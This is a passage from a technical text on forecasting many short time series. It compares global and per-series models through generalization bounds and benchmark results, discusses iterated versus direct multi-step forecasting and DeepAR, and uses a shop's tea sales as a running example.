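*Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete construction, in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, carries out the per-series calculation internally. Its first layers copy recent values next to each observation, which turns the input into rows of training data like the shop's. The later layers perform gradient descent on the squared error of a linear autoregression, and the network then outputs the forecast. With its own parameters fixed, the same network can forecast any series from an autoregressive process with up to a chosen number of lags, provided that the regression on that series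 is well conditioned. The paper proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. In its simulations, the error of trained transformers did fall as the input series grew longer.

A network that reproduces per-series least squares is also unstable on records as short as the tea's. Matching per-series forecasts is a weak standard for short series, where a shared function is useful only if its forecasts differ from the per-series ones.

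In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) simulated autoregressions with five lags, drawing new coefficients for every series, and trained a network to estimate the coefficients from a single record of 12 to 64 observations. Its squared errors were 24% to 49% lower than those of maximum likelihood, the standard per-series method, depending on the coefficient. The series shared a model family but not parameter values. The network in effect learned how much weight to give a short record, much as partial pooling does when estimating a mean.

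The network was better on average, but maximum likelihood remained better when the fourth coefficient was strongly negative. In a similar experiment with exponential smoothing, the two methods converged as the series grew longer. The simulated test series also came from the same population as the training series, which favours the network. But a network trained only on simulated exponential smoothing series did well on the 1,001 real series of the M-competition. Its mean absolute percentage error was 17.33%, compared with 18.55% for maximum likelihood and 17.63% for the best of five per-series ways of fitting exponential smoothing models.

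### Counting the functions a forecaster can choose from

The second premise concerns the generalization gap, the difference between a model's expected error on new data and its average error on the training data. Suppose a forecaster fixes one function in advance and observes $N$ independent losses, each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average differs from the expected loss by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. If the forecaster picks the best of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate functions, any of them may look good by chance, so the bound is multiplied by $|\mathcal{H}|$. Setting this larger bound equal to a tolerance $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a bound on the gap.

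With $K$ independent series, each worth $N$ observations, the sample size is $NK$. A local approach chooses a function from $\mathcal{H}_i$ for each series, so three candidates per series amount to $3^K$ candidates for the collection. A global approach chooses once, from a set $\mathcal{J}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{out}}^{\text{local}} < E_{\text{in}}^{\text{local}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log \prod_{i=1}^{K}|\mathcal{H}_i| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}},$$

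$$E_{\text{out}}^{\text{global}} < E_{\text{in}}^{\text{global}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{J}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

If every series has $h$ candidates, the local numerator contains $K \log h$. The $K$ cancels, leaving roughly $\sqrt{\log h / 2N}$. Adding series does not tighten the local bound, because each one requires choosing another function. In the global bound, adding series increases the denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged.

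The shop's two-lag regression has three coefficients. A computer usually stores each as a 64-bit number, so there are at most $2^{192}$ versions of the model. For 498 products with $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 154$, the bound on the gap is 0.66 for separate models and 0.03 for a shared one. This value of $N$ is generous because neighbouring weeks are not independent. For the tea alone, with four rows, the bound is 4.1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

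These bounds require the series to be independent, but not to follow the same distribution. Similarity between the series affects the other term, $E_{\text{in}}^{\text{global}}$, which is the training error that remains after choosing the best single function. This error can be large when the series are dissimilar and the lags few. Montero-Manso and Hyndman assume that the global model is flexible enough to match the local training error, which the equivalence result permits. They also note that for one series considered in isolation, with the same candidate functions for both approaches, the bound favours the local model. The argument for the global model concerns average error over the whole collection.

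### Room for more lags

If both approaches reach the same training error, their guarantees are equal when $\prod_i |\mathcal{H}_i| = |\mathcal{J}|$. For autoregressions with one 64-bit coefficient per lag, $L_i$ lags in the model for series $i$ and $G$ lags in the global model, this becomes

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} 2^{64L_i} = 2^{64G}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i.$$

By this count, one model with 996 lags is no riskier than 498 models with two lags each. The shop could not fit the 996-lag model, because no product has more than 156 weeks of data. Record length is therefore likely to limit a global model's memory long before overfitting does. A per-series model can support far fewer lags. Fitting 40 lags to one series takes at least 80 observations, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman consider 10 to 100 observations per coefficient more realistic. They therefore recommend making a global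 model more complex than any of the local models it replaces, by giving it a longer memory, adding nonlinear terms or fitting a separate model to each of several groups of series.

### Results on benchmark collections

Their experiments use deliberately simple global models. The basic one is a linear regression on lags. They rescale each series, stack the rows from all the series, and fit the regression by least squares. It gets no information about seasonality, whereas the per-series benchmarks, which include automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing, are given the seasonal period. The global models forecast more than one step ahead by iterating one-step forecasts.

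The 617 monthly series of the M-competition (M1) range from macroeconomic to demographic data, so they have no obvious common pattern. A single linear model with 25 lags still had a lower MASE on them than every per-series benchmark. It has 25 coefficients, while automatic ARIMA estimated about 1,600 for the same series. Increasing the number of lags from 12 to 13 cut the error by almost 30%. With 13 lags, a model can take the latest month's value and add the change that followed the same month a year earlier, so much of the benefit of a long memory probably came from seasonality.

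The later M4 competition had 100,000 series, of which 23,000 were yearly. A single regression on 12 lags and their squares, with 24 coefficients shared by all the yearly series, had a MASE of 3.01 on them. That would have placed it second in the contest on that measure.

Given enough lags, the linear global model beat the per-series benchmarks on almost every collection. The exceptions were CIF2016, with 72 series from banking and simulations, and FRED-MD, with 107 US macroeconomic indicators. It beat two of the three benchmarks on each. Both collections are small, which fits the theory, but the global model also beat the benchmarks on an even smaller collection of 56 regional series of COVID-19 deaths, so the number of series does not fully explain the exceptions.

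Adding lags made the forecasts worse in two other collections, a retailer's weekly profits per product and monthly sales of car parts. Both have long runs of zeros, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation for the result. In both collections, global models with very few lags beat the per-series benchmarks by a wide margin. That is encouraging for a shop with young products, which have only enough history for a few lags.

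Training and test errors directly support the second premise. Across the M1, M3, M4 and tourism collections, the per-series models tended to fit the training data better than the global ones, but their accuracy fell more when they forecast one step ahead on new data. Even a global neural network with thousands of parameters had a smaller gap between training and test error. The main weakness of the per-series models was therefore overfitting, as the green tea calculations would suggest, rather than an inability to represent complicated patterns.

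Another experiment split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each. Together, the ten models were more accurate than a single model fitted to all the series. Series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full collection, so Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute the gain to added complexity, not similarity. The gain is unlikely to carry over to a new product, because it comes from fitting the particular series in each group, and a new series belongs to none of the groups. Each group's model was also trained on only a tenth as much data as the single model.

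Similarity between the series mattered most when a single model, limited to 12 lags, was trained on all of M4, from hourly to yearly series. The table gives the MASE of one-step-ahead forecasts.

| Model | MASE |
|---|---|
| Per-series ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Per-series exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| Per-series Theta (exponential smoothing with drift) | 0.775 |
| Global linear | 0.928 |
| Global linear, one model per frequency | 0.856 |
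| Global neural network | 0.815 |
| Global neural network, one model per frequency | 0.763 |
| Global neural network with frequency and series features | 0.760 |

The plain global models did clearly worse than the per-series ones. Twelve values cover half a day of an hourly series but twelve years of a yearly one, and a model given only the values can easily confuse the two. Adding the frequency and statistics computed from each series removed the disadvantage. The statistics partly make up for the models' short memory because they can summarise more history than the 12 lags contain, though a six-week-old product has little history to summarise. The neural network also handled the mixture of series better than the linear model. A simulation study, *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), likewise found complex nonlinear global models competitive with linear ones when series differ,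 while per-series linear models worked best on long series with known linear patterns.

### A bound for a series outside the training set

All these results concern later values of series in the training set. Montero-Manso and Hyndman state that they do not aim to forecast new series, and their factor $NK$ counts observations of the training series. Forecasting the green tea needs a different bound, which can be derived from the same inequality.

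Suppose the $K$ training series are independent draws from a population and the new series is another draw. Fix a forecasting function $g$, hide the last $H$ values of each training series, and let $Y_i$ be the loss of $g$ on the hidden values of series $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The $Y_i$ are independent, and each has an expected value equal to the expected loss of $g$ on the new series. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with $K$ in place of $N$:

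$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} Y_i - \mathrm{E}[Y]\right| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2Kt^2}.$$

Multiplying by $|\mathcal{J}|$ to allow for the choice of $g$, and solving for $t$ as before, gives

$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{J}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

The sample size is now the number of series. A fourth year of data on an old product may show more precisely how well $g$ forecasts that product, but it does not add another product. With 64-bit coefficients and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term takes these values:

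| Model and collection | Coefficients | Series | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly, linear | 25 | 617 | 0.95 |
| The shop's regression | 3 | 498 | 0.37 |
| Full M4, linear | 12 | 100,000 | 0.05 |

For the shop's established products, the same three coefficients had a bound of 0.03. The M1 model did well on the later months of its own 617 series but has almost no guarantee on a new one. Even 0.05 is not small in practice, since it amounts to ten points on the symmetric percentage error, a common score that runs from 0 to 200.

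The derivation also requires the training losses to come from the same situation as the new forecast. A shop that wants a guarantee for six-week-old products should measure the loss of $g$ on old products, using only their first six weeks as input. Each old product then supplies one example of a launch, however long it has been on sale.

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studies how to learn from many tasks so as to do well on new ones from the same environment. The theory requires enough tasks and enough examples of each. When the tasks share a set of neural network features, the number of examples needed per task is of order $a + b/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, $b$ measures the complexity of the possible features, and $a$ is what one task would need if the right features were already known. Adding tasks reduces the number needed per task towards $a$, but not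 below it.

### When the new series is too short to identify

The memory argument is hard to apply to short series. In the experiments, the shortest series in a collection limited how many lags the model could use. On the monthly series of the M3 competition, the linear model's error was still falling as lags were added when it reached this limit, and it never came close to the per-series benchmarks. To study longer memories, Montero-Manso and Hyndman had to drop the shorter series. The linear model then overtook the benchmarks, but a forecaster of new products cannot drop those series. The shop could keep a long-memory model for established products and fit another with at most six lags for the tea, but the second model would lose the inputs that let it distinguish unlike series.

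This partly supports the objection in *Position* (2026) by Dai, Cai and colleagues that time series from different domains come from incompatible processes, so training one universal model on them is an ill-posed problem. By the equivalence result, the objection does not hold when the input is long enough to show which process is at work. But if two processes have looked the same so far and are about to diverge, a single function must give them the same forecast. A per-series model given the same few values can't tell them apart either, but a global model's forecast also depends on which kind of series was more common in its training data. If most of the old products that started like the tea were seasonal gifts that soon faded, the model will tend to forecast a fall for the tea too.

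More series cannot fully replace a longer record. *Tensor Decompositions Meet Control Theory* (2023) studies collections in which each series comes from one of several unknown linear systems, without labels to show which. Given enough series, its algorithm can recover all the systems from short records, but each record needs at least $6(s+1)$ observations, where $s$ is roughly the number of steps needed to determine a system's hidden state from its inputs and outputs. With $s = 1$, each record needs 12 observations, twice as many as the tea has. Any method needs some minimum length, because records shorter than $s$ do not determine the parameters of even one system. Forecasting a system tolerably is easier than recovering it exactly, so a useful forecast may need fewer observations.

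### Similar dynamics and simultaneous movements

*Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mariet, 2018) treats each series as a single training example. Its sequence-to-sequence model uses $m$ series of length $T$ to learn a function that predicts the last value of a series from the earlier ones, then applies that function to predict the next value. For neural networks of limited depth and width, the complexity term in the generalization bound scales as $\sqrt{T/m}$, because longer inputs allow more complicated functions while each series still counts as only one example. For separate linear models, one per series, it scales as $\sqrt{\log m / T}$.

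With the shop's 498 products and 156 weeks, the two expressions are 0.56 and 0.20, which favours separate models. With only six weeks of sales per product, they are 0.11 and 1.02, which favours the shared one. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures do not give the point where the advantage switches, but they show how strongly it depends on the length of the series. Shared models have the advantage when there are many more series than time steps.

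The shop's regression, which pools short windows from all products, is what Kuznetsov and Mariet call a hybrid model. The bound for a hybrid model is the smaller of two expressions, one like the sequence-to-sequence bound and one like the local bound, so it can be favourable both with many short series and with a few long ones. They add that this does not make hybrid models better than local ones, because a separate function for each series may fit the training data more closely.

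Their theory also distinguishes series that follow similar dynamics from series that move together at the same time. Similar dynamics make it easier for one function to fit all the series, but series that move together carry less information than their number suggests. If the forecaster can divide the $m$ series into $k$ groups so that those within each group are nearly independent, the bound grows to $\sqrt{kT/m}$, as though there were only $m/k$ series. The shop, for example, has 498 products but data from only three Christmases, and a mild December would have affected most of its hot drinks at once. Montero-Manso and Hyndman assume there is no such dependence when they multiply $N$ by $K$, and the bound for unseen series relies on the same assumption.

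Kuznetsov and Mariet's bounds for shared and local models both contain a further term, the discrepancy, which accounts for changes in the relation between past and future values. Pooling can reduce the discrepancy when many series follow the same cycle but start at random points in it, because together they cover every phase even though no single series shows a full cycle. A shop gets some of this benefit if it launches products throughout the year, but not if it launches them all in September. Kuznetsov and Mariet also construct a case in which the discrepancy is zero for local models and substantial for the shared one, so neither approach is always safer when conditions change.

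### Limits of worst-case bounds

A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman call the comparison of bounds a heuristic and describe their bounds as "necessarily loose". For example, storing the M1 model's 25 coefficients with 16 bits instead of 64 would hardly change its forecasts, yet the bound for an unseen series would fall from 0.95 to 0.48. Much of the original figure therefore comes from how functions are counted. The model may still forecast well, although a bound of 0.95 gives no assurance that it will.

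The bounds also cover only average performance across tasks. Baxter points out that good expected performance does not rule out very bad results on some tasks, and uses Markov's inequality to limit how common they can be. If the expected loss on new series is 0.1, up to 20% of those series may have a loss of 0.5 or more, and the inequality does not identify which ones.

Testing the model on held-out products gives a much tighter guarantee. Suppose the shop trains its regression on 398 products and measures its loss on the first weeks of the other 100. Because the function is fixed before the test, $|\mathcal{J}| = 1$ and the margin is $\sqrt{\log(40)/200} = 0.14$, however many coefficients the model has. The bound from training alone would be 0.41. The test still assumes that products are independent and that a new launch comes from the same population, but it measures the error on new products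 directly.

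## Iterated one-step-ahead prediction

The shop orders four weeks of tea at a time, but its two-lag regression predicts only one week ahead. Iterated forecasting reaches the later weeks by applying the same model repeatedly, using each prediction as if it were an observed sale. A one-step model needs very little history from each product, so the method suits collections of short series. But an error in the model affects every later week as well as the first.

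### The algorithm and its alternatives

For a global model with $p$ lags, the procedure is as follows.

1. If the series have very different levels, divide each one by its own average.
2. From every series, take each run of $p$ consecutive values as inputs and the value that follows as the target.
3. Stack these rows from all the series and fit one function $f$ to them.
4. Apply $f$ to the last $p$ values of the series to be forecast.
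5. Append the prediction to the series and apply $f$ to the last $p$ values again. Stop after $H$ predictions and undo the scaling.

In symbols, the forecast for step $h$ is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = f(\tilde{y}_{T+h-1}, \dots, \tilde{y}_{T+h-p}), \qquad \tilde{y}_t = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } t \le T,\\ \hat{y}_t & \text{if } t > T.\end{cases}$$

With the invented coefficients used earlier, the forecast for the tea's seventh week was 16.4 packets. The forecast for week eight is $3 + 0.5 \times 16.4 + 0.3 \times 16 = 16.0$, and repeating the step gives 15.9 for week nine and 15.8 for week ten. From week nine onwards, both inputs are predictions. The forecasts approach 15, because the regression predicts 15 when both inputs are 15.

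A direct strategy avoids the feedback by fitting a separate model $f_h$ for each step, so the shop would fit one regression for next week, another for the week after, and so on. A whole-horizon model has $H$ outputs and predicts all the weeks at once. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb and co-authors, 2011) describes these strategies and two mixtures. One mixture fits a model for each step and uses the predictions for earlier steps as inputs. The other divides the horizon into blocks and fits a model to each block. *Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent list, which includes iterating a single model that outputs a block.

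| Strategy, for $H=4$ and two lags | Models | Reads its own predictions | Training rows from a six-week series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 1 | yes | 4 |
| Iterated in blocks of two | 1, with two outputs | yes | 3 |
| Direct | 4 | no | 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| Whole horizon | 1, with four outputs | no | 1 |

### Why it suits short series

A series of length $T$ gives $T-p$ rows for a one-step model but only $T-p-h+1$ for a model of step $h$, because the target lies further from the inputs. Suppose a shop has 500 products that all went on sale six weeks ago, and its models use weekly sales with $p=2$. Pooling the products gives 2,000 rows for a one-step model and 500 for a four-step model. If the products were only five weeks old, there would be 1,500 one-step rows and no four-step rows.

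The advantage depends on the age of the products in the training data, not the age of the product being forecast. The shop in the running example has 498 products with 156 weeks each, which yield 76,692 one-step rows and 75,198 four-step rows, a difference of 2%. The shop could fit a direct four-week model to the old products and apply it to the tea, because the model needs only two observed weeks as input. The difference in row count matters when most of the products are young, as in a new shop, or when the shop trains only on the first weeks of each launch.

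Even then, four times as many rows do not always make the estimates much better. If sales follow the mean-reverting model from earlier, with coefficient $\phi$, a known mean and independent products, the correct four-step forecast multiplies the latest deviation from the mean by $\phi^4$. An iterated forecaster estimates $\phi$ from 2,000 rows and raises it to the fourth power, while a direct forecaster estimates $\phi^4$ from 500 rows. When $\phi = 0.5$, the large-sample standard errors of the multiplier are about 0.010 for the iterated forecaster and 0.045 for the direct one. When $\phi = 0.9$, they are about 0.028 and 0.034. Iteration helps less with persistent series because raising an estimate near 1 to the fourth power magnifies its error.

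These calculations also assume that the one-step model is correct. Suppose customers stock up every fourth week, so that a deviation in one week tends to return four weeks later at 80% of its size, and the weeks in between are unrelated. A one-lag model would estimate $\phi$ as roughly zero, and its iterated forecasts would equal the mean for every week. A direct four-step model, which regresses each week's value on the value four weeks earlier, would give a coefficient of 0.8. Iteration would also work with a four-lag model, but a six-week-old product would then supply only two rows of training data.

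### How errors compound

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.9 and a product has just sold 10 packets more than its mean. The table compares forecasts from three values of $\phi$.

| Coefficient | Excess after one week | Four-step multiplier | Excess after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (true) | 9.0 packets | 0.656 | 6.6 packets |
| 0.70 (one short series) | 7.0 packets | 0.240 | 2.4 packets |
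| 0.88 (pooled) | 8.8 packets | 0.600 | 6.0 packets |

The forecast from the per-series estimate is off by 2 packets at one week and by more than 4 at four weeks, while the forecast from the pooled estimate is off by 0.2 and 0.6. A per-series estimate this low would not be unusual, since the average estimate from 18 observations is about 0.69 under the small-sample bias formula given earlier. Pooling is therefore useful for iterated forecasts, because iteration magnifies the estimation error that pooling reduces.

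For a small error $\delta$ in $\phi$, the error in the $h$-step multiplier is roughly $h\phi^{h-1}\delta$. With $\phi = 0.9$, this grows until the ninth or tenth step and then shrinks, because the correct and incorrect forecasts both approach the mean. The error stays bounded as long as the estimated coefficient is below 1. But noisy data can produce an estimate of 1.05, and iterating that weekly for a year multiplies the starting deviation by more than 12. A shop that forecasts far ahead should check how its fitted model behaves when iterated, as well as its one-step error.

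Later weeks are also harder to forecast under any strategy, because more can happen before they arrive. With $\phi = 0.9$ and perfectly known parameters, the expected squared error at four weeks is three times that at one week. This makes some measurements of error accumulation hard to interpret. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that neural networks had errors up to 28.8% higher when given their own predictions as inputs instead of the true values. But the true values reflect shocks that occurred after the forecast was made, so even a perfect model would do worse without them. The paper still describes iterated forecasting as a strong baseline, and tries to improve it with a correction model.

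### Averages, nonlinear models and sampled paths

Feeding in a mean causes no bias when the model is linear, apart from estimation error. In a nonlinear model it does, because the average of $f(Y)$ generally differs from $f$ applied to the average of $Y$. If $Y$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, then approximately

$$\mathrm{E}[f(Y)] \approx f(m) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)\,v.$$

Suppose a product's expected sales are 20 packets after a week in which it sells 15 or more, and 10 packets after any other week. Next week it will sell either 12 or 20, with equal probability. The mean is 16, and applying the rule to that mean gives a forecast of 20 for the week after. The correct mean is 15, the average of 10 and 20, because next week's sales have a 50% chance of falling below the threshold.

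The remedy is to simulate many possible futures, called sample paths. For each path, the forecaster draws a value from the predicted distribution for the first week, feeds it into the model, draws a value for the second week, and continues to the end of the horizon. The averages and quantiles across paths serve as the forecast. In the example, half the paths continue from 12 and half from 20, so their average for the second week approaches 15.

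Sample paths also capture how the weeks depend on one another, which matters for a shop that orders once every four weeks. In the tea's two-lag regression with normal noise of standard deviation 3, the four weekly forecasts add up to 64 packets, and the 0.9 quantile of total sales is 78. Adding the four weekly 0.9 quantiles gives 82, which is too high because sales are unlikely to be that good in all four weeks. Treating the weeks as independent gives 73, which is too low because a good week tends to be followed by another. With sample paths, the shop adds up the sales in each path and takes the quantile of the totals.

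Simulation also adds sampling error. The standard error of that quantile estimate is about 1.9 packets with 100 paths and about 0.6 with 1,000. The paths also leave out parameter uncertainty, unless the forecaster draws new parameters for each path. Leaving it out would make the range of simulated futures far too narrow for a model fitted to six weeks of data on one product.

### Training on real values and forecasting from predicted ones

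During training, a one-step model's inputs are all real values. When it forecasts, its inputs include its own earlier predictions, which can differ systematically from real data. Predicted means, for instance, are smoother than sales. A neural network that wasn't trained on smooth stretches of sales may make odd predictions from them, and those predictions become inputs to the next step. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) calls training on real values "teacher forcing" and the mismatch "exposure bias". Sampled paths reduce the mismatch because the draws vary roughly as much as real sales do, provided the predicted distribution is right.

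Another remedy is to train the model the way the forecaster will use it. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes variants that iterate the model during fitting and minimise the error at step $h$. Scheduled sampling, a technique from language modelling, replaces some of the real inputs with the model's own predictions during training. The multi-step loss leaves fewer training examples in short series, because each example needs a real value $h$ steps ahead. A model with two lags and a four-step loss gets only one example from a product with six weeks of history, the same number as a direct model.

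Chaining direct models together can cause the same mismatch. *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) trained separate networks for lead times of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps, and combined them to forecast the lead times in between. The combined forecasts fluctuated wildly because each network had trained on normally distributed inputs but received inputs with a different distribution from the network before it. When used individually, the direct networks beat the iterated one only at very short lead times.

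### DeepAR

The standard example of an iterated global model is DeepAR, a recurrent neural network developed at Amazon. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) introduced it in *DeepAR*, and Salinas, Flunkert and colleagues (2020) published the journal version. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its state, from one time step to the next. For series $i$, DeepAR updates the state $u_{i,t}$ from the previous state, the previous value of the series and the known inputs $x_{i,t}$ for the current step, such as the week of the year:

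$$u_{i,t} = g(u_{i,t-1},\, y_{i,t-1},\, x_{i,t}).$$

The state then determines the parameters of a probability distribution for $y_{i,t}$. For real-valued data, this can be a normal distribution, whose parameters are its mean and standard deviation. For sales counts, Salinas and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$, which suits products whose sales have a variance greater than their mean.

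Training chooses one set of network weights for all the series by maximising the total log-likelihood of the observed values, each given the real values before it:

$$\sum_i \sum_t \log p(y_{i,t} \mid u_{i,t}).$$

DeepAR is trained to predict one step ahead. To forecast, it first processes the known history to update its state. It then draws a value from the predicted distribution, feeds that value back as the previous observation, and repeats this to the end of the horizon, which produces sample paths like those described above.

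DeepAR's state gives it a memory with no fixed number of lags, but training uses windows of a fixed length, and many products are younger than the window. Salinas and colleagues let a window begin before the product's first sale and fill the missing values with zeros, so the training data include launches. They also input the product's age, measured from its first observation, so the network can distinguish a product that was not yet on sale from one that nobody bought. Montero-Manso and Hyndman likewise assume series of equal length in their proofs and suggest padding shorter ones with care.

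The coffee has no sales, so it starts from a window of zeros. The network's initial state and the "previous value" for the first week are also zero, so the first distribution it predicts depends on what it learned from other launches and on the coffee's other inputs, such as the date and the product category. DeepAR draws the first week's sales from that distribution, then feeds each draw back in to predict the next week. Once real sales arrive, they replace the draws without any retraining.

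Product levels can differ by several orders of magnitude, so DeepAR divides each series' past values by a scale factor and multiplies the predicted mean by the same factor. The factor is one plus the average of the history in the window. For the tea, with six weeks of sales, it is 15.3. For the coffee, it is 1, so the network has to infer the sales level from the other inputs. Including padded zeros in the average can make the factor too small. If the window were 52 weeks long and the average included 46 padded zeros, the tea's factor would drop to 2.7.

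Salinas and colleagues also select training windows with probability proportional to the scale factor, so that the network trains on enough examples from the few very large series. A product that sells 1,000 packets a week then appears about 90 times as often as one that sells 10. That makes sense for a retailer whose revenue comes mostly from large sellers, but it gives less weight to products that start small, as many new products do.

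Salinas and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch between training and forecasting but saw no harm from it. In their preliminary experiments, scheduled sampling did not significantly improve accuracy, and it slowed training. Later results on long horizons, described below, are less reassuring. The retail data used by Salinas and colleagues included products introduced shortly before the forecast date, but the average scores combine old and new products, so they do not show how well the padding works.

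DeepAR is an old model, but companies kept using it well after 2017. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (2022) describes a labour planning system that uses it to forecast attendance, including for series with little or no history. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) lists later global models, including TimeGrad, which also forecasts step by step, and N-BEATS, N-HiTS, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and PatchTST, which output several steps at once. According to *To See Far, Look Close* (Ma, Mu and colleagues, 2026), this direct approach became the norm in research on long horizons after Informer, a 2021 model.

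### Experiments with iterated and direct forecasts

The largest classical comparison is by Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*. They fitted a separate linear autoregression to each of 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, re-estimating the models every month as a forecaster would have done at the time. The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast, averaged over series, so values above 1 favour iteration. BIC is a selection criterion like the AIC, but it penalises extra lags more heavily.

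| Series and lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| All, lags chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| All, lags chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

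The differences are mostly small, and iterated forecasts do better relative to direct ones as the horizon lengthens. But for the 35 price, wage and money series, direct forecasts clearly beat iterated forecasts from models with few lags. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to dependence on values more than four lags back. The advantage disappears with 12 lags, just as adding lags fixed the problem with the four-week stocking cycle above. This supports giving an iterated global model as many lags as the series allow. Six-week-old products allow few, so a direct model may be safer if the shop has older products to train it on.

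Every model in this study had at least 120 observations, so the study doesn't test a cold start. The pattern does fit an explanation based on estimation error, since direct forecasts did slightly better relative to iterated ones in the second half of the test period, when there was more data to estimate them from. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann similarly conclude from theory and simulations that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, while direct forecasts may do better when the model gets the dynamics wrong. A later version, *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, adds that the method of choosing lags also affects the result and that neither approach is always better.

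Nonlinear models have produced less consistent results. Ben Taieb and co-authors compared the five strategies at a 56-day horizon on 111 daily series of cash withdrawals from the NN5 forecasting competition, each about two years long. The strategies with several outputs did best. Green and colleagues cite later studies that favour direct forecasts and one that favours iterated ones.

Hybrid methods are designed to combine the low variance of iterated forecasts with the robustness of direct ones. One such method, Rectify, makes an iterated forecast, then computes that forecast's past errors at each step and fits direct models to predict them. If the one-step model is nearly right, the direct models have little to correct. But the direct models still need training data $h$ steps ahead, so on very short series they have the same shortage of data as any other direct model.

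Green and colleagues generalised Rectify by letting any strategy correct any other, with blocks of any length that divides the horizon evenly. They ran 1,080 experiments covering 18 data sets, five types of model, horizons of 10 to 80 steps and three random seeds. In over 84% of the experiments, the best new combination had a lower error than the best existing strategy. The average reduction in error ranged from 5% for random forests to 28% for a recurrent network.

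Those gains probably overstate what a forecaster would get, because there are many more new combinations than old strategies, and the best of a larger set tends to look better by chance. A horizon of 80 has ten possible block lengths, so there are 100 ways to pair an iterated forecast with an iterated correction. In the full comparison with a standard feedforward network, none of the existing strategies was significantly better than another. All the models used 160 lags as input, and the shortest series had 966 observations, so the results provide little evidence about products with little history.

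Results conflict on whether large neural networks should forecast long horizons directly or iteratively. *The Power of Architecture* found that transformers predicting the whole horizon did significantly better than transformers that generated it piece by piece, and attributed the difference to accumulated errors and exposure bias. Ma and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they trained eight network designs to output blocks of various lengths and iterated the blocks to reach the full horizon. Networks trained to output short blocks, usually of 96 or 192 steps, tended to beat those trained to output the whole horizon. They also report that a single network could beat separate networks trained for each horizon.

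They argue that errors in the distant future dominate training and leave the network with a poor fit to the near future. In support, they show that a network trained to output 720 steps forecasts the first 96 worse than a network trained to output only those 96. Some of the reported advantage may again come from picking the best of several block lengths. Their setting also suits iteration better than a product launch does. With 720 observed inputs and blocks of 96, a 720-step forecast takes eight passes, and the last pass still has 48 observed values among its inputs. The tea's two-lag model has only predictions as inputs from its third step onwards. A shop with enough data could apply the idea on a smaller scale by predicting two weeks at a time, which halves the number of times predictions become inputs but loses one training row per product.

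### Whole-horizon output in pretrained models

Pretrained models have moved from iteration towards predicting the horizon in one pass. The first Chronos, which Amazon released in 2024, converted each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and generated the future one token at a time, as a language model does. Like DeepAR, it sampled many paths. Chronos-2 instead outputs 21 quantiles for every future step in a single pass. Google Research's *TimesFM-3*, released in August 2026, also forecasts in a single pass, whereas earlier TimesFM models generated one block of values after another. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) describes another design, in which dedicated forecast tokens read the history.

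Speed is one clear reason for the change. A token-by-token model needs 64 sequential passes to forecast 64 steps of each path, though it can run the paths in parallel. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Chronos-2 is far more accurate than its predecessors, but it also has new training data and a new architecture. The variants that Ansari and colleagues tested differ in size, training data and input length, so none of them isolates the effect of predicting all steps at once.

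The main statistical argument for iteration hardly applies to these models. Their developers train them on very large collections that include many long series, so losing a few training rows at the end of each series has almost no effect. Chronos-2's training also varies the number of output blocks at random, which lets one model serve many horizons. It ignores missing target values, so a series too short for the whole horizon can still contribute to the early steps. The argument still applies when a forecaster fits a small model to mostly young series, which provide plenty of one-step rows but few four-step rows.

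Whole-horizon quantiles also don't determine the quantiles of a total. Chronos-2 can give the 0.9 quantile of tea sales for each of the next four weeks, but the shop needs the 0.9 quantile of the four-week total for its order. In the earlier example that was 78 packets, but the shop could have arrived at 73 or 82 from the weekly quantiles alone. The shop would have to add an assumption about how sales in different weeks depend on each other, train a model on four-week totals, or go back to sampling paths.

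## Forecasting a series that has no observations yet

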